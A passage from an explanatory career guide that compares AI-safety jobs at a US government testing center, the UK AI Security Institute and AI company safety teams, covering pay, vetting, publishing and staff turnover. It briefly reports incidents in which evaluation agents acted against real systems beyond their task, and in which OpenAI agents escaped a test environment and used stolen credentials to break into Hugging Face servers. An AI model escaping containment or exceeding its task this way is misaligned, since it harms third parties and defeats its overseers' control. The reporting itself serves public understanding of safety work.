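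Publication would be the best safeguard, since outsiders could then see whether officials had softened a result. Christiano argued in September that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and a government testing center is well placed to verify them. But if its findings on American models stay inside the government, the public has to take officials' word for them, much as it now takes the companies'. The center's staff probably have more influence than the executive order suggests, but how much depends on which officials choose to listen, and an applicant can't see that from outside.

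### What a short stay gives a researcher

Most of the jobs have an end date, so the next job matters. The best-known alumni have done well. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to her Concordia profile. Christiano runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and in September 2026 joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he sits on the Safety and Security Committee. Chris Fall went to a Washington think tank.

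These careers are weak evidence of what the center does for an ordinary engineer's career. Kelly and Fall had already held senior government jobs, and Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback there, the method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. All three would have had good options without the center. Much less is known about where the center's technical staff have gone.

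Still, Kelly's and Christiano's moves show that time at the center doesn't put AI companies off, and may well appeal to them. Kelly reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before going to work for one of them. Nothing suggests that the later job affected the agreements, but anyone testing a company's model while hoping to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Moving from an AI company to the center looks harder at the moment. If the Washington Post's account is right, Collin Burns lost the director's job because he had worked at Anthropic. That is one case at the political level, and it doesn't show that the center would turn away a research engineer with the same background.

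The skills should transfer well, because companies and other governments also need people who can test models. Staff get to know people at five of the leading developers and in the security agencies. These contacts may be worth more than the technical training, which a good engineer could get elsewhere.

A security clearance is a less certain benefit. Lutnick's statement put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations, while the June order assigned classified testing to other agencies. The job notices suggest that most posts may not come with a clearance, so someone who wants to leave government with one should ask before accepting an offer.

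The main professional drawback is doing work that nobody outside can see. Companies share unreleased models in confidence, and the halt to publication has left staff with less to show for their work on them. People in Applied Systems or Partnerships can point to papers or public guidance, but someone in Cyber or Frontier Assessment could spend two years on important tests of American models and have little to show a hiring committee. That would hurt someone applying for academic jobs more than someone applying to AI companies, where interviewers can test skills directly and former colleagues can vouch for applicants.

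How much these considerations matter also depends on how soon someone expects very powerful AI. Christiano thinks full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. In November he told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. On that view, someone who takes a job mainly for skills and contacts might gain them too late to use them, and the center's work in the next few months matters most. This makes its current staff more valuable but doesn't help a newcomer much while no team is hiring. Someone who expects slower progress can more easily treat a few years there as training, and can wait until the center has a permanent director.

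## Compared with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute

While the center isn't hiring, people who want to do this kind of work have two main alternatives. One is a safety team at an AI company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the center's British counterpart. This is roughly how the three compared in late November 2026:

| | The US center | UK AISI | AI companies |
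|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, agent security, measurement | Similar risks, plus alignment, control and AI's influence on people | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment, mostly in the company's own models |
| Access to models | Unreleased models from five companies, by agreement | Unreleased models from several companies, by agreement | The company's own models, including during training |
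| Publishing | Guidance and reports on Chinese models, but apparently not on particular American ones | Regular papers and reports, including on its own mistakes | Whatever the company approves |
| Influence on releases | Advice only | Advice only | Direct, though executives decide |
| Pay | About $122,000 to $197,000 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) | Generally higher, often with shares |
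| Job security | Fixed term, usually four years at most | Growing budget, recent changes of leadership | Depends on the company; OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams repeatedly |
| Who can apply | US citizens | Almost any nationality for technical jobs, with exceptions | Anyone who can get permission to work |

### What the British budget pays for

The center's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The AI Security Institute's *About* page puts UK AISI's funding at £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which makes the center's budget closer to one-ninth. The gap will probably grow, because the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan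 for AI* (2026) announced the funding but did not give a period for the spending.

The money supports more than 100 technical staff, who also get priority access to a national computing program worth over £1.5 billion that they share with other researchers. A team that size has enough people to do research that doesn't feed directly into the next model test. UK AISI studies alignment and control, and it has more than £15 million for grants, some of which supports researchers elsewhere. The center has no team for either subject, which probably matters more than pay to someone who mainly wants to work on those problems.

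Pay at the AI Security Institute is fairly similar to pay at the center. The institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* lists five salary levels, from £65,000–£75,000 up to £145,000. The top salary is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the center's maximum. Nearly half of it is a "technical talent allowance" added to the base civil service salary.

The pension is generous, but the employer's 28.97% contribution applies only to base salary, not the allowance. For someone at the top level, it comes to about £22,000 a year, or 15% of total pay.

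AI companies generally pay experienced researchers much more than the US or UK government does, and the gap tends to widen with seniority because government pay scales are capped. Applicants should compare actual offers, including the likely value of any shares.

### Who can get in, and when

UK AISI is much more open to foreigners than the center. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status in Britain, among others.

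Security vetting narrows this somewhat. The two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but the cyber team has a "strong preference" for candidates eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check, which puts recent arrivals at a disadvantage. Chemical and biological work may be closed to most foreigners. According to a 2025 repost of the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* notice for that team, the job required Developed Vetting, which largely restricted it to UK nationals.

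Timing is a problem in Britain too. In late November UK AISI said on its careers page that it had no open technical roles, although it listed a post for a workplace technology engineer to support its own systems. The cyber team was still taking expressions of interest. UK AISI had closed applications for a model transparency post on 7 June, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice, and for its Misuse Red Team on 30 September. It seems to hire in rounds, so the lack of vacancies is less discouraging than the center's hiring stop. The extra £120 million should also help.

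### Publishing and influence in Britain

UK AISI's clearest advantage over the center, for a researcher who needs a public record, is its freedom to publish. Its *Misuse Red Team* notice lists published work on automated ways to break models' safeguards, on attackers tampering with training data, and on the misuse of agents. UK AISI has also compared Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models on cyber tasks, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The center has published similar reports on Chinese models, so this work alone doesn't set UK AISI apart.

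A better test is whether its staff can publish something embarrassing. In August UK AISI reported that during one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. Staff had given the agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, described tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests, and said most evaluation work could resume. The center has published nothing comparable about itself.

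Staff still face limits on what they can publish and say. If they find a way around a company's safeguards, they have good reason to tell the company before publishing, and may have to leave out details that would help an attacker. As civil servants, they also can't disclose official information without permission or campaign publicly against government policy.

UK AISI can't block a release, and most of the companies it tests are American, so its influence depends on persuading them. Its Misuse Red Team shares findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as with officials, to inform deployment decisions. That description comes from a job notice UK AISI wrote to attract applicants, but companies do have a practical reason to listen when a tester shows them how to break their product.

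UK AISI's influence within the British government is easier to see. Jade Leung, who was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). At the end of November, the institute's two directors published an open letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

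That closeness carries the same danger as at the center, because politicians who listen to a testing body can also pressure it. UK AISI's leadership isn't especially stable either. In June, Adam Beaumont was interim director and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors and Irving was no longer chief scientist. UK AISI looks like the safer choice because its budget is growing and its staff are still publishing.

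### Working inside a company

A company's own researchers can study a model while it is still in training, change how it is trained, and compare the results. Outside testers can't count on being able to do this. Company researchers may also learn of an accident before anyone else. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's safety staff worked on the investigation, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could investigate only because OpenAI brought it in.

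OpenAI's safety work covers both testing and alignment. The company says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Some of its researchers have worked on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, which is more closely related to loss of control than most of the center's published tests are.

Safety staff at a company are also closer to decisions about releasing models. When OpenAI reorganized its safety teams, it promised a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", TNW reported. But a direct role doesn't give a researcher a veto, and the people who make the final decision also want to sell the model. Government testers have less access, but they work for an agency that has no product to launch.

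OpenAI's safety teams have not lasted long. TNW's account lists three that it closed in under two years:

- **Superalignment.** OpenAI announced this team in 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- **AGI Readiness.** This team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.
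- **Mission Alignment.** OpenAI disbanded this team in February 2026 after 16 months.

A fourth case is disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The disagreement seems to be more about what to call the change than about who now does the work. People don't necessarily lose their jobs in reorganizations like these, but someone who joined to work on a particular problem could find that the team for it no longer exists.

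### The OpenAI dismissals

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed what each of them did.

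*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) details the four-page letter and separate posts in which the three gave their side. Korbak said OpenAI had cited, only verbally, the way Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

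Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The accounts don't fully contradict each other, because OpenAI could have objected to how Korbak shared something with METR without objecting to the safety concerns themselves. But researchers who deal with outside auditors have reason to worry on either account. Even if the three broke the rules, their colleagues still don't know exactly what is allowed, and the problem is worse if they didn't. The letter said the abrupt firings were chilling the company's open culture and warned that OpenAI might use them to justify giving auditors less access.

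OpenAI has faced this complaint before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. None of this shows how Anthropic or Google DeepMind treat their researchers. Fear of speaking out also extends beyond companies, as the former officials who described the center's new ties to the White House would speak only anonymously.

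### Two candidates

No team at the center is hiring. Otherwise, it would be a good match for a machine-learning engineer who is a US citizen, has no security clearance and wants to test models for dangerous capabilities, since most of its posts don't require a clearance.

If the engineer is most interested in cyber risks, UK AISI's cyber team does very similar work. Its staff build simulated networks for models to attack, and they tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before release. Submitting an expression of interest takes little effort, but the engineer would probably have to move to Britain and would lack the two years' residence that vetting usually requires. A mid-level offer of £105,000 to £115,000 would be worth about $141,000 to $154,000. For biological risks, the vetting requirements probably rule out Britain, which leaves the companies now and the center's Chem/Bio team if it reopens.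 In either field, a company would probably pay the most and give the earliest access to new models, but the engineer would lose some independence and mostly test that company's models.

For a researcher from outside the US who wants to study alignment, UK AISI is a much better fit than the center, which hires only US citizens and has no alignment team. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI advertised for people to study misalignment and develop ways of testing for it, according to a repost of its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice. The researcher would have to wait for the next hiring round but could look into UK AISI's grants in the meantime.

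The companies are open to this researcher too, though a job in the US would need a visa. Another order like June's, which cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, could also hinder a foreign employee's research. A job at Google DeepMind's London headquarters would not need a US visa.

The choice between a company and UK AISI depends largely on the research someone wants to do. They need to be inside a company to change how a frontier model is trained and see whether it behaves better, but would do better at UK AISI if they want to compare several companies' models and publish the results.
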